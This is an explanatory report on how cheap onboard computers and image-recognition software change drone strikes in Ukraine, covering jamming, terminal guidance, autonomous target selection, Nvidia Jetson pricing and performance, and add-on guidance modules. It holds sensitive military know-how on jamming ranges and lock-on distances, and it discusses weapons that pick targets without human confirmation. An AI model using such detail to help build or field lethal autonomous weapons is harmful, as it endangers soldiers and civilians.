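# Autonomous targeting with onboard computer vision: what cheap chips change about drone strikes

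## How a strike drone reaches its target, and what onboard vision replaces

A strike drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries an explosive charge to a target and usually crashes into it. The most common kind is the first-person view (FPV) drone, a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers by hand while watching its camera feed through goggles. A loitering munition is usually bigger and flies farther. It stays over an area until a target appears, then dives into the target. Both came into everyday use after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. By 2025, more than 500 Ukrainian companies were building 4.5 million FPV drones a year, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an interview study from the Australian Army's research centre.

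Most of these drones depend on a radio link, which both armies work hard to jam with radio noise. One response has been to mount a small computer on the drone and run image-recognition software on it in flight, which is called edge computing or onboard computing. How useful the computer is depends on what an attack without one requires and where that attack fails.

### One attack from launch to impact

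Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served on a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas region for six months in 2024 and 2025 and kept a tally of what happened to its flights (Jajcay 2025, *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*).

The drones had four propellers, measured seven to twelve inches a side and carried up to 1.5 kilograms of explosive. When a request for an attack came in, the crew prepared a drone. About a quarter of the time they found a fault that grounded it, most often in the radio receiver for the pilot's commands or in the video transmitter. If the drone worked, the crew then needed a free radio frequency. In busy sectors up to a dozen teams shared a handful of frequencies, and the wait could last half an hour.

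The pilot flew the drone over two radio links, one carrying commands out and the other carrying video back, at distances of up to ten kilometres. The drone had no compass, satellite receiver or inertial navigation (instruments that estimate position from the craft's own movements), so the pilot relied on knowledge of the terrain and spoken directions from a navigator, who usually had the same video plus other reconnaissance feeds. The pilot then had to spot the target in the video, line up and fly into it. When everything went well, the drone hit the target about 15 minutes after the request.

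Flying an FPV drone to its target by hand also takes skill. These drones were developed from racing drones and cannot really hover or fly slowly, and the pilot controls tilt, turn and power throughout the flight. Ukraine's basic course lasts about five weeks, and becoming proficient can take months.

So an ordinary FPV attack uses no satellite signal, and jamming would often make one useless anyway. Satellite navigation matters for heavier and longer-range weapons, which nobody can guide from landmark to landmark, and jamming can severely reduce their accuracy. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that the accuracy of Excalibur, a guided artillery shell, fell from 70 percent to 6 percent under Russian electronic warfare at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive.

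In 43 percent of the sorties Jajcay's team flew, the drone hit the right target and its charge went off. The rate falls to between 20 and 30 percent if it includes missions the team turned down because of weather, faults or interference. Enemy jamming was the largest cause of failure, bringing down 31 percent of the sorties flown. Ukraine's own jammers, switched on without warning, accounted for about 3 percent, and interference from other drones for at least 3 percent more. In about 10 percent, the drone hit but the charge failed. If those categories do not overlap, roughly a tenth of sorties remain for everything else, including missed targets, trees, power lines and dead batteries.

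That figure comes from one team in one sector, but it falls within the range that Ukrainian operators gave in interviews for *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They said most cheap FPV missions succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, and highly skilled pilots typically reach 30 to 50 percent.

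### Why the last few hundred metres fail

Jajcay calls the unreliable radio link the greatest obstacle by far. The link is at its worst close to the target, partly because of where jammers are placed. CSIS describes Russia using large, powerful equipment to disrupt signals over wide areas and portable jammers to protect valuable objects within a radius of about 200 to 300 metres. Portable jammers spread quickly, and Kostiuk and colleagues describe jammers shrinking during 2023 from truck-mounted systems weighing several tons to personal devices of 1 to 30 kilograms.

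The defender has the advantage near the target, because in open air the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. Suppose the pilot's transmitter is 10 kilometres from the drone, and a jammer of equal power on the same frequency is 250 metres from it. The jammer is 40 times closer, so its noise reaches the drone's receiver 1,600 times (40 × 40) as strongly as the pilot's commands. The two signals would have been equally strong when the drone was 5 kilometres from both the pilot and the jammer. Better antennas and a change of frequency help the pilot, but each metre flown towards the target still worsens the ratio.

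Hills and buildings block these signals, so a drone can lose its link as it descends toward a target on the ground. Jajcay's team sometimes worked around this by climbing, pointing the drone at the target and letting inertia carry it after the link was lost. This method is poorly suited to hitting something as small as a doorway, and a target on the far side of a tall building could be out of reach.

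Signal delay is a problem when the target is moving. CSIS puts the delay at two to three seconds, in which a truck at 40 kilometres an hour covers 22 to 33 metres. A pilot could hardly fly such a sensitive drone with that much lag, so the figure probably describes bad links rather than typical ones. Even a much shorter delay makes it harder to hit a truck that is crossing the drone's path or driving straight at it.

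Besides using onboard vision, crews can get around jamming by moving to frequencies the jammers do not cover. Molloy found that FPV control links mostly used two bands in 2023, at 868 and 915 megahertz, but by 2025 had spread over a range from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, more than the jammers along the front could cover. Crews can also replace the radio link with a thin fibre-optic cable that the drone unreels behind it. Jammers cannot affect the cable, and the pilot keeps a clear picture down to the ground and even inside buildings. In January 2026 such drones typically flew 15 to 25 kilometres. They are heavier and slower than radio drones, the cable snags on trees, and Jajcay put the price of one with 10 kilometres of cable at about twice that of a comparable radio drone. Fibre keeps the pilot in control until the end of the attack, while onboard vision is designed for the link to fail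 and has software fly the rest of the way.

### Three jobs a camera and a computer can do

The term "AI drone" covers several different machines. CSIS notes that people in Ukraine often call any uncrewed vehicle with some basic automatic function "autonomous." A drone's software may follow a target that a person has picked, navigate, or pick the target itself, and it may do one of these without the others.

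In the final stretch, software that follows the target replaces the radio link and some of the pilot's skill. The pilot flies the drone by hand until the target is in view, then selects it on the screen, and the software locks on to that object in the image. In the next stage, called terminal guidance, the software compares each new camera frame with earlier ones, works out where the object has moved and steers towards it until impact. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* likens this to the focus tracking on a decent camera. Kostiuk and colleagues explain that the simplest versions track a patch of contrast and need no training data. These versions can lose a truck that drives into shadow, because the patch no longer looks the same. More advanced versions add target recognition, software that labels what an object is, and can keep following the truck because they recognise it as one.

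Terminal guidance works only after lock-on, so a pilot still has to fly the drone the kilometres needed to bring the target within reach. If the link fails too early, the mission may end before the automatic phase can begin, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*. Precision is also limited. Operators told CSIS that the drone is likely to hit a tank or a trench, but not necessarily at its weakest point.

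Visual navigation means finding the way from camera images. The software can match the ground below to stored pictures with known coordinates, or estimate how far the drone has moved from how the ground shifts between frames. This replaces the satellite signal for a long-range drone and could replace the navigator's spoken directions for an FPV drone. Trench Art (2026) reports that some of the best medium-range strike drones of Ukraine's special operations forces now carry a matching system as a backup for when the link to the operator drops. Visual navigation only brings a drone to a location, which is enough to attack a refinery but not a truck that may have moved.

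When onboard software picks the target, it replaces a person's judgement about what to hit. This builds on target recognition. The same software can draw a box around a truck on a pilot's screen or send the drone into the truck, depending on whether anyone has to approve the strike. An outsider could not tell from the circuit board which of the two a drone was set up to do.

In a trial described by the Kyiv Independent, people chose the target before the strike drone took off, and software then did nearly all the flying. A V-BAT, an American reconnaissance drone, photographed the practice target, a civilian car, from every angle. A cheap strike drone called the D4 then used those photographs, its own camera and onboard software to find the car. Light rain blurred the lens, and the D4 wandered off course for about 20 minutes. Its operators did not intervene, and it corrected itself and reached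 the car.

Analysts and drone developers disagree about how close software is to picking targets well. Kate Bondar of CSIS told the Kyiv Independent that the systems can tell a tank from a human, but that nobody had solved the problem of telling a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes vision modules for FPV drones, said one-off demonstrations of full autonomy were already feasible but mass deployment was still far off. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a later Ukrainian investigation into Russia's autonomous long-range weapons, published by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN in late 2026, argues that existing hardware and software already allow a drone to search an area, choose a target and attack it with no operator. These positions are closer than they sound, because a drone can pick targets on its own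 long before it picks them reliably. Whether anyone fields such a drone depends on how many wrong picks they will accept.

### What a person can still stop

A target is human-selected if a person picks it before the drone steers itself there, and machine-selected if the software picks it without a person confirming it. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) makes a similar distinction, defining autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets based on sensor processing instead of human inputs. Legal definitions differ in ways that matter for the rules discussed later.

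Debate about these weapons mostly relies on three phrases, which Human Rights Watch defined for weapons in 2012. A weapon with a human in the loop selects targets and delivers force "only with a human command". A weapon with a human on the loop selects and attacks targets by itself, supervised by an operator who can override it. A weapon with the human out of the loop needs no human input. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) attributes the phrases' appeal to their simplicity.

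The three arrangements differ in what happens if the person does nothing. With a person in the loop, the attack does not happen without a command. With a person on the loop, it goes ahead unless they stop it. With a person out of the loop, it goes ahead and no one is there to stop it.

| Arrangement | Who picks the target | If the person does nothing | If the radio link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FPV drone | The pilot | No attack | The attack usually fails |
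| Lock-on with terminal guidance | The pilot | No attack | After lock-on, the drone flies on and nobody can call it off |
| Software proposes, person confirms (in the loop) | A person, from the software's suggestions | No attack | No attack unless someone has already confirmed |
| Person supervises (on the loop) | The software | The attack goes ahead | The drone breaks off or attacks without a possible veto, depending on its design |
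| No person involved (out of the loop) | The software | The attack goes ahead | No change |

Jamming upsets the scheme in the fourth column. An operator on the loop sends a veto by radio, so the operator can lose the ability to veto just as the drone nears a defended target. In 2012, Human Rights Watch counted weapons with very limited supervision as effectively out of the loop, and a jammer can put a drone in that condition without anyone intending it.

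Lock-on also blurs the phrases because it separates the choice of target from the impact. CSIS writes that Ukrainian practice keeps a human in the loop, and also that a drone which locks on from outside jamming range "proceeds without a human in the loop". Both statements are true of the same attack, because a person chooses the target but no one can change it during the last stretch. By 2025, according to CSIS, recognition software was locking on at an average of 1 kilometre in combat. A drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour covers that distance in a minute, which is long enough for a targeted truck to pull up beside an ambulance.

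Human confirmation can also become a weak check. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN relay a 2025 concern from Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that when software suggests targets quickly, operators have less time to check each one and may come to trust the suggestions more than their own judgement. Such a target still counts as human-selected because someone approved it, but the value of that approval depends on how much time they had and what they could see.

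### Old functions, new price

None of the three jobs is new. The US Air Force was testing bombs that used stored images to find their targets by 1974. The best-documented early system guided the Tomahawk, an American cruise missile. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory recommended a sensor that matched the height of the land below to stored elevation maps (Mitzel, 2024). A television camera then improved the accuracy by matching pictures of the ground to stored ones. Carr and Sobek (1980) presented this camera system, the Digital Scene Matching Area Correlator (DSMAC), as an "autonomous missile guidance concept". Tomahawks carried it in the 1980s, and the United States used it in strikes against Iraq.

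DSMAC did one of the three jobs, finding the way, with very little computing. Irani and Christ explain the method in *Image Processing for Tomahawk Scene Matching*. Weeks or months before a flight, analysts took a reconnaissance photograph of a place along the route, lowered its resolution and turned it into a map of black and white cells, each showing whether that spot was brighter or darker than its surroundings. As the missile flew over that place, its camera took a quick series of pictures, and its electronics processed them in the same way. The computer laid each picture over the map in every possible position and counted the matching cells. The position with the most matches was probably the missile's location.

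A wrong position could get the highest count by chance, so an early version took three pictures in a row and accepted a result only if at least two of the three matches agreed with the missile's known speed, height and attitude. The images were coarse partly because the hardware was limited. The work of matching grows with the fourth power of the resolution, so doubling the resolution requires 16 times as much computation. Coarse images also helped because fine detail changes between the photograph and the flight, while the broad pattern lasts. Planners still had to forecast moving shadows and seasonal foliage. People chose the target before launch, and the missile only worked out its own position.

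The other two jobs also have a history. CSIS traces the object tracking of the American drone maker Skydio back to 2014, when the company developed it for consumer drones that followed athletes. Picking a target without a person is older still. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition in service since the 1990s, searches an area for radar signals and dives on the radar that sends them. An active radar is about the easiest military target to recognise because it emits a signal that the Harpy's radio sensor can detect. Telling a tank from a tractor with a camera is harder.

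The computer has become smaller and cheaper, and more people can get one. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN compare two generations of Russian equipment. The scene-matching unit on the Kh-101 cruise missile weighs about 20 kilograms, and the missile processes its data on an Intel i386 chip running at about 25 megahertz. The same kind of navigation now fits on a credit-card-sized civilian computer with a 1.5 to 1.8 gigahertz processor. The Fourth Law's vision modules cost roughly $70, according to the Kyiv Independent, while the materials for a single FPV sortie in Jajcay's team cost about $500.

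Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN argue that price also changes how much error an army will accept. They write that even if the software is wrong 25 percent of the time, the number of cheap weapons makes up for the errors. That is correct if a mistake only wastes a drone, but when software selects the target, a mistake can also mean that the drone hits something else.

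## The Nvidia Jetson and its rivals: what a small computer can do on a drone

The best-known computer for running image recognition on a drone is the Jetson, a family of small, low-power boards from the American chipmaker Nvidia. The smaller ones are about the size of a bank card. Every Jetson pairs an ordinary processor with a graphics processor (GPU), which does many simple calculations at once. Image recognition consists almost entirely of such calculations.

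Nvidia sells these boards for robots, factory cameras and civilian drones. Wing, the drone delivery company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, uses them in its fleet, according to Nvidia (2026). Researchers have used them to find fruit (*Towards Practical Precision Agriculture*, 2026) and weeds (*Improving Lightweight Weed Detection via Knowledge Distillation*, 2025). *Computing on the Fly* (Butler, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop of 47 experts on non-military drones, who expected onboard computing to help spot wildfires, carry medicine to rural hospitals and inspect America's 615,000 bridges. Soldiers can buy the same hardware. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that the drone, used in July 2026, ran on an Nvidia minicomputer that Nvidia does not sell in Russia but resellers supply. Some in the United States have proposed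 limiting sales of such boards.

### Finding an object and following it

A detector is a program that takes in one image and returns a list of boxes. Each box has a label, such as "truck", and a score between 0 and 1 for how well that part of the image fits the label. The developer sets a threshold, and the software discards every box that scores below it. Lowering the threshold finds more of the trucks but also labels more other things as trucks, so choosing it requires deciding whether missed trucks or false detections are worse.

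A tracker is software that follows an object after lock-on. It usually searches only the area around the object's last position, so it needs far less computation than a detector, but it can drift onto something else. Engineers often run the detector a few times a second to correct the tracker, which runs on every frame in between.

A drone needs only a tracker to follow a target its pilot has picked. It needs a detector to find a target itself, and the detector requires a faster computer and labelled pictures for training.

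### Why the models fit on a small chip

Most current detectors are neural networks, which process an image through a long series of multiplications and additions. The multipliers, called weights, come from training on labelled images. A larger network is usually more accurate but needs more computation per image. Detectors became small enough to run on a drone partly because shrinking a network reduces its accuracy much less than its size.

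YOLO, a family of object detectors, is short for "you only look once", because the network finds every object in a single pass over the image. The *Quick Start Guide* from Ultralytics, which publishes several of these models, lists five sizes of the 2026 version, YOLO26, with files ranging from 5.3 to 113 megabytes. Ultralytics reports that the smallest scores 40.9 and the largest 57.5 on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs that researchers use as a common test. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines how many objects the detector finds, how many of its detections are false and how closely its boxes fit.

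Developers can also train a small network to imitate a large one, a method called distillation, so that only the small one has to run on the drone. The weed detection study trained the smallest model in an earlier YOLO version to imitate the largest, then ran the small one on a Jetson.

Networks also run faster with lower-precision numbers, which take less memory and less time to multiply. Developers normally train networks with 32-bit numbers, but a finished network often works nearly as well when its numbers are rounded to 16 or even 8 bits, although 8 bits allow only 256 different values. *A Unified Framework for License Plate Identification and Character-Recognition* (2026) measured the gain on a Jetson Orin Nano, currently Nvidia's entry-level board. Its number-plate reader handled 44.6 images a second at 32 bits, 89.2 at 16 and 147 at 8, while memory use fell from 840 to 315 megabytes.

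Rounding reduces accuracy somewhat, by an amount that depends on the chip and the conversion software. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Vendor-Guided Optimizations on Edge NPUs*, converted the same mid-sized detector to 8 bits for several commercial chips. The detector scored 45.2 before conversion. Afterward, with basic settings, it scored 44.8 on one chip and 41.7 on another. 8-bit arithmetic is also not always faster. When Ultralytics ran its smallest detector on Nvidia's most expensive board, the AGX Thor, the 8-bit version was slightly slower than the 16-bit one and scored 5 points lower.

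Finally, developers can start with networks published by Ultralytics and others that already recognise the everyday objects in the COCO dataset. By 2019 Nvidia was advertising a tutorial that would have a beginner running live object detection in a couple of hours. Pretrained networks may have done as much as the hardware to spread onboard vision, since training a detector from scratch takes many labelled images and far more computing power than running one.

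### Nine years of Jetson prices

In March 2017 Nvidia offered the Jetson TX2 developer kit, a board with connectors for a camera and other equipment, for $599. The module that manufacturers build into products cost $399 each in orders of 1,000. It drew less than 7.5 watts in its most efficient mode and less than 15 at full speed.

Two years later the Jetson Nano kit cost $99 and drew 5 or 10 watts. In Nvidia's own tests it ran a small detector at 39 images a second, against 1 on the Raspberry Pi 3, a popular hobby computer. Nvidia rated the Nano at 472 billion operations a second, or 0.47 TOPS (trillions of operations per second), the unit makers now usually use.

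Nvidia introduced the Orin Nano in 2022, with modules at $199 and $299. The company said it had up to 80 times the AI performance of the Jetson Nano, but benchmarks in the same announcement showed 30 times the performance, which Nvidia expected software to raise to about 45. The figure of 80 seems to come from dividing the Orin Nano's 40 TOPS by the Nano's 0.47, but the first rating is for 8-bit numbers and the second is for 16-bit numbers. At 16 bits, the ratio is only about 21.

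The Orin Nano developer kit went on sale in 2023 at $499. In December 2024 Nvidia cut the price to $249, renamed the kit the Orin Nano Super, and raised its rating from 40 TOPS to 67. The hardware did not change. Nvidia said a software update let the chip run at a higher clock speed and draw up to 25 watts instead of 15, and existing owners could install it too. Efficiency at full power stayed at about 2.7 TOPS per watt.

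Notebookcheck's *Nvidia quietly increases Jetson prices by up to 101%* reported that Nvidia raised prices across the whole Jetson range in July 2026 without explanation. Nvidia's *Jetson Orin Nano Super Developer Kit* page now lists the kit at $399. JetsonHacks (2026), a newsletter for Jetson developers, noted that this is 60 percent more than before the rise but still $100 below the 2023 launch price. The old Jetson Nano module rose from $99 to $199, and the kit for the much faster AGX Orin from $1,999 to $3,499. Industry observers blame the cost of memory chips. A shortage of older memory has also led Nvidia to end production of some older modules early, according to Tom's Hardware.

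| Board | Year | Price of the developer kit | Power | Headline speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson TX2 | 2017 | $599 | 7.5 to 15 W | About twice its predecessor, the TX1 |
| Jetson Nano | 2019 | $99 | 5 to 10 W | 0.47 TOPS (16-bit) |
| Orin Nano | 2023 | $499 | 7 to 15 W | 40 TOPS (8-bit) |
| Orin Nano Super | December 2024 | $249, then $399 from July 2026 | 7 to 25 W | 67 TOPS (8-bit) |
| Orin Nano 2 | Due in the first half of 2027 | Not given at the announcement | 15 W mode announced | 78 TOPS |

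Every Orin kit has sold for well over the $99 price of the 2019 Jetson Nano, but the price of a given amount of computing has fallen. At 16-bit precision, the Nano cost about $210 per trillion operations a second, and the Orin Nano Super costs about $23 even after the price rise.

### Cheaper chips from other makers

The Jetson has had rivals from the start. Nvidia's 2019 tests included a board with Google's Edge TPU, a chip built only to run neural networks. It ran a small detector at 48 images a second, compared with 39 for the Jetson Nano, but failed to run 11 of the 14 test programs. Specialised chips support a limited set of operations, and a network that needs others may run slowly or not at all. Nvidia chose the tests, but the weakness is real, and it helps explain why developers accept Jetson prices. When those prices rose in July 2026, robot developers on the Open Robotics forum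 discussed boards with AMD, Intel and Qualcomm chips in a thread titled *Nvidia Jetson price increase by up to 100%*. The first post described the Jetson's software and community as the most mature.

The specialised chips have improved since. The Israeli company Hailo sells the Hailo-8, a chip rated at 26 TOPS that can be added to a Raspberry Pi. Dubinsky compared it with a Jetson Orin Nano in *YOLO26 at ~5 W*, published on a personal website, with both running at about 5 watts. The Hailo-8 was faster on the three smaller YOLO26 models, but the Jetson was more accurate at every model size.

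Chinese makers also sell complete boxes. The Fogwise Airbox from Radxa, rated at 32 TOPS, cost about $330 in June 2024, when Nvidia's kit cost $499. CNX Software's *$249 NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano Super Developer Kit targets generative AI applications* (2024) called the Airbox's price very competitive for the time. By December 2024 Nvidia was selling a board with twice the Airbox's rated speed for $249. The Jetson now costs $399, more than the Airbox did, but it still offers more rated speed per dollar.

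The cheapest choice is to use no AI chip. *Does YOLO26 Truly Offer Advantages Over Its Predecessors for Edge Deployment?* (2026), a study of cameras that watch for dead fish on fish farms, ran small detectors on the main processor of a Raspberry Pi 5. One of the smallest processed 6.7 images a second, and mid-sized ones processed about 1. Those speeds are enough for counting dead fish, but at 6.7 images a second, a drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour travels 2.5 metres between processed images.

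### What 67 trillion operations a second buys

Those ratings are enormous compared with what a small detector needs. YOLOv8n, a widely used one, takes roughly 9 billion operations per image. The figure is typical for its class: *Real-time Object Detection and Associated Hardware Accelerators Targeting Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lists 4.6 to 7 billion for several older compact detectors, which work on smaller images. At 30 images a second, the usual rate of a video camera, the sum is:

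9 billion × 30 = 270 billion operations a second, or about 0.3 TOPS.

That is less than half a percent of the Orin Nano Super's 67 TOPS. In theory, the board could process more than 7,000 images a second.

Published tests fall far short of that. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) tested small detectors for drone photographs on an Orin Nano at its original 40-TOPS rating and measured 24 to 42 images a second. *Replay Pruning and Few-Bit Integer Inference for Hardware-Efficient Speed-Sign Recognition* (2026) ran YOLOv8n at 102 images a second on a bigger board, the AGX Orin, in a reduced-power mode. That is about 0.9 trillion operations a second, on a board that Ultralytics lists at 275 TOPS.

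Part of the gap comes from how Nvidia counts operations. The 67 TOPS figure is for "sparse" networks, in which the developer has set half of the weights to zero in a regular pattern so that the chip can skip them. Most published detectors haven't been modified this way. The "dense" figure, with nothing skipped, is 33 TOPS, and a network running on 16-bit numbers gets 17 trillion operations a second. All three figures are for a board running at 25 watts. Setting it to 7 or 15 watts to save the battery makes it slower.

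Memory accounts for more of the gap between a chip's rated and actual speed. The chip has to fetch the weights and each layer's half-finished results, and its multiplying units often sit idle until the data arrive. Nvidia's next board, the Orin Nano 2, is rated only 16 percent higher than the Super, yet Nvidia says it runs models twice as fast and credits improved calculating units and faster memory.

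Software also has to shrink and reformat each camera picture before the network can use it, and turn the network's raw output into boxes afterwards. In the number-plate study, the network took 4.7 of the 6.8 milliseconds per image, and these other steps took the rest. Jo and colleagues tested four chips, from Hailo and the South Korean makers DeepX and Mobilint, on three tasks. They found that each maker's full software package cut the total time per image by 10 to 71 percent compared with converting the network alone, but lowered accuracy in 8 of the 12 combinations of chip and task. On one task, the chips ranked differently when the researchers timed the whole process instead of the chip alone, so a buyer who compares only chip speeds could pick the wrong one.

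None of this matters much for one small detector, because a board that wastes 97 percent of its rated speed still keeps up with the camera. This is also why a vision module like The Fourth Law's can cost about $70, far less than any current Jetson. Heavier models need the spare capacity. Nvidia measured the Orin Nano Super at 6 images a second on Grounding DINO, a detector that looks for whatever a written description names instead of choosing from a fixed list.

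### Racing on one camera

Drone racing is a public test of fast flight using onboard vision. Pilots or computers fly small quadcopters through a series of gates, and the fastest wins.

In 2019 autonomous drones were much slower than a professional human pilot. MAVLab, the team from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands that won a $1 million contest for autonomous drones, flew the course in 11 seconds at its best, while the professional pilot Gabriel Kocher took six, Fortune (2019) reported.

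Four years later, Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich and Intel described a drone called Swift in the journal *Nature*. It won 15 of 25 head-to-head races against three human champions, and its best time beat the fastest human time by half a second. Swift carried its own camera, motion sensor and computer, a Jetson TX2 board that was by then six years old. The improvement was in the software, which learned to fly by trial and error in simulation.

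Human pilots could often carry on after clipping a gate, but Swift had no training in recovering from a crash. The humans could also cope with a change of lighting, while Swift's vision depended on the track looking much as it had during training.

In April 2025 MAVLab's drone won the first championship of the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL), against 13 other teams. It then beat three human world champions in knockout rounds, according to DroneXL (2026). The European Space Agency, whose researchers had earlier worked on the control method, called it the first time an autonomous drone had beaten human champions in an international competition (ESA, 2025). A neural network steered the drone directly, updating its commands 500 times a second.

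A human won the next final, in January 2026, when the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim beat the drone of TII Racing, a team from an Abu Dhabi research institute, in a best-of-nine match. Dajani (2026), in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, describes Kim waiting for the machine to make a mistake, and winning when it did. TII Racing had the fastest autonomous lap of the event, at 12.032 seconds, according to tbreak's *Man vs Machine*. The two finals had different teams and pilots, so the results do not establish a trend, but they do suggest that the best machines and the best humans are now closely matched.

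The rules make the result relevant to drones that have lost their satellite signal. DroneDJ (2026) reports that every autonomous drone in 2026 had one forward-facing colour camera and a motion sensor, with no satellite positioning, laser scanner or outside tracking system. A small drone can therefore fly at racing speed without a radio link, using a single camera and a motion sensor.

But the conditions were easy. The races took place in an exhibition hall, without wind, rain or dust. The gates did not move, the teams knew what they looked like, and nobody hid them or built decoys. Every gate was a correct target, so the drone never had to choose what to fly at. Racing is good evidence that a drone can steer itself and find its way over a short, known course, but almost no evidence that it can tell a truck from a tractor.

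### What still limits a small drone

In the tests on drone photographs, the Orin Nano drew 11.4 watts. The motors of a quadcopter big enough to carry a 1.5-kilogram charge draw hundreds, so the computer shortens the flight only slightly. Heat is a bigger problem. A hot chip slows down to avoid damage, and Butler and colleagues warn that this makes the delay between image and command irregular at moments when a drone has the least margin for keeping stable. The Raspberry Pi in the fish farm study had a fan to keep it running at full speed.

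The camera limits how far away the software can recognise anything. Small detectors typically shrink each picture to 640 pixels across before processing it. A lens with a 90-degree field of view captures a strip 200 metres wide at a distance of 100 metres, so a six-metre truck seen from the side is about 19 pixels long. At 500 metres it is about four pixels long, too few for a detector to do much with. CSIS gives an average lock-on distance of 1 kilometre in combat, which implies narrower lenses or much finer images.

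Finer images take longer to process. Doubling the width and height of the picture quadruples the work, so a board that handled 40 images a second would handle about 10. *LAF-YOLOv10* reports a smaller slowdown from adding a network stage for small objects. The extra stage made the network 2.9 points more accurate than YOLO11n, a standard small detector, but cut the speed on the Orin Nano from 37 images a second to 24. The paper gives 20 images a second as the usual minimum for drones flying below 30 kilometres an hour. FPV drones often fly faster than that, so the chip's advertised speed begins to matter again.

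Training images are the hardest part to buy. The published networks were trained on COCO, whose 80 categories include people, cars and trucks but no tanks or artillery, and most of its photographs were taken from the ground. A drone's camera views the target from above, and the target is often small, blurred or half covered by a net. A detector for that view needs many labelled pictures taken from it, in different seasons and weather, and a faster chip does not supply them. Butler and colleagues describe the general problem for civilian drones, which is that a network can stay within its limits throughout training and then violate them in a new situation.

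## Ukraine's add-on guidance modules for short-range drones

Ukraine's FPV drones got onboard vision mainly through add-on guidance modules, each a small camera and computer that a workshop or factory fits to a drone another company designed. The best documented is the TFL-1, made by Yaroslav Azhnyuk's company, The Fourth Law. It steers the drone for the last 400 to 500 metres of an attack, and the pilot does everything before that, including picking the target. Estimates of how much the module helps differ widely, and so does the quality of the evidence behind them.

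### Who does what in an attack

The pilot launches the drone and flies it by hand towards the target over the usual radio link. In a demonstration described by CSIS, part of the pilot's video was enlarged, and when a truck appeared there, the pilot flipped a switch. A red square marked the truck and the software took over the flying. One program tracked the truck while another controlled the drone, and a neural network kept updating the truck's outline.

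At 60 kilometres an hour the drone flies the remaining distance in 24 to 30 seconds.

Portable jammers reach about 200 to 300 metres, so a module that locks on at 400 to 500 metres leaves the pilot a strip 100 to 300 metres deep in which the link still works and the target is close enough to lock onto. The drone crosses that strip in 6 to 18 seconds. In that time the pilot has to spot the target, confirm what it is and turn on the automatic guidance, or the drone will be as exposed to jamming as an ordinary FPV drone.

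Drone makers told CSIS that the VGI-9 is one of the most widely used modules. If the link holds after lock-on, its pilot can still adjust the aim, for instance towards thinner armour. The ZIR module, about the size of a bar of soap, helps more with finding targets. Its software labels objects in the picture, including infantry, tanks, artillery and civilian cars, and its maker gives a lock-on distance of 1 kilometre. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* puts the automatic part of the flight at 100 to 1,000 metres, citing Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study.

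CSIS also reports that soldiers learn to use these functions in 30 minutes to a day. That covers switching the module on, but a pilot still has to fly the drone to within 500 metres of a truck, and most of the five-week basic course is about flying. The module takes over for the hardest few seconds, when the target is moving and the picture is breaking up.

The Fourth Law presents the TFL-1 as the first of five steps. The company told CSIS that the other four are dropping bombs automatically so that the drone can return, finding targets automatically, navigating without satellites, and taking off and landing without a pilot. Ukraine's Arms Monitor already lists a bombing module, the TFL-2, as a product. DroneXL (2026) reported in July that the guidance module had moved from retrofit kits into a certified production drone and remained at "Level 1", where a human picks every target.

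### Ten out of ten, then half of twenty

The first combat numbers came from soldiers. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* cites a report in the French newspaper *Le Monde* about a front-line unit that bought a first batch of TFL-1 modules despite doubts. Its first ten launches all hit, some of them at targets the pilot's signal could not reach, and the unit ordered 30 more modules. The 412th Nemesis brigade bought 100, and one of its pilots said roughly half of the first 20 strikes succeeded.

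With only ten launches, a module that hits 75 percent of the time would still score ten out of ten about once in 18 such tests. Ten hits in 20 is compatible with a true rate of about 30 to 70 percent. The conditions also differed, since Velhan attributes the perfect score to test data and the lower one to combat. Nemesis's figure is more useful because it comes from the front and a buyer had no reason to understate it. An engineer in the same account called reliable AI guidance "extremely difficult", especially against soldiers on foot when the drone has no advanced camera.

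In September 2025 Vyriy, a large Ukrainian drone maker, began mass-producing a drone with the TFL-1 built in. Litnarovych, in *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones*, quotes Azhnyuk, whose company makes the module, as saying that it made strikes two to four times as effective and raised the cost by 10 percent. Azhnyuk gave no starting hit rate, and the claim means little without one. A hit rate can rise fourfold only if it starts at 25 percent or less.

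In Jajcay's tally, a good crew succeeded on 43 percent of its sorties and lost about 37 percent to radio trouble of all kinds. If a module had saved all of those lost sorties, and the charges had then failed as often as they did on the team's other hits, the success rate would have been about 73 percent, or 1.7 times the original. That is close to a ceiling, since it assumes the pilot always achieved lock-on before losing the link. Azhnyuk's range may well be right for crews that hit 10 or 15 percent of the time, but it cannot be right for the best ones.

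### The CSIS estimate

The most quoted figures come from a March 2025 CSIS study, which puts the success rate at 10 to 20 percent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 percent with it. The figures are not based on a dataset, but on several interviewees from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies who agreed that they were correct. The interviewees knew the subject well, but some worked for companies that sell these systems.

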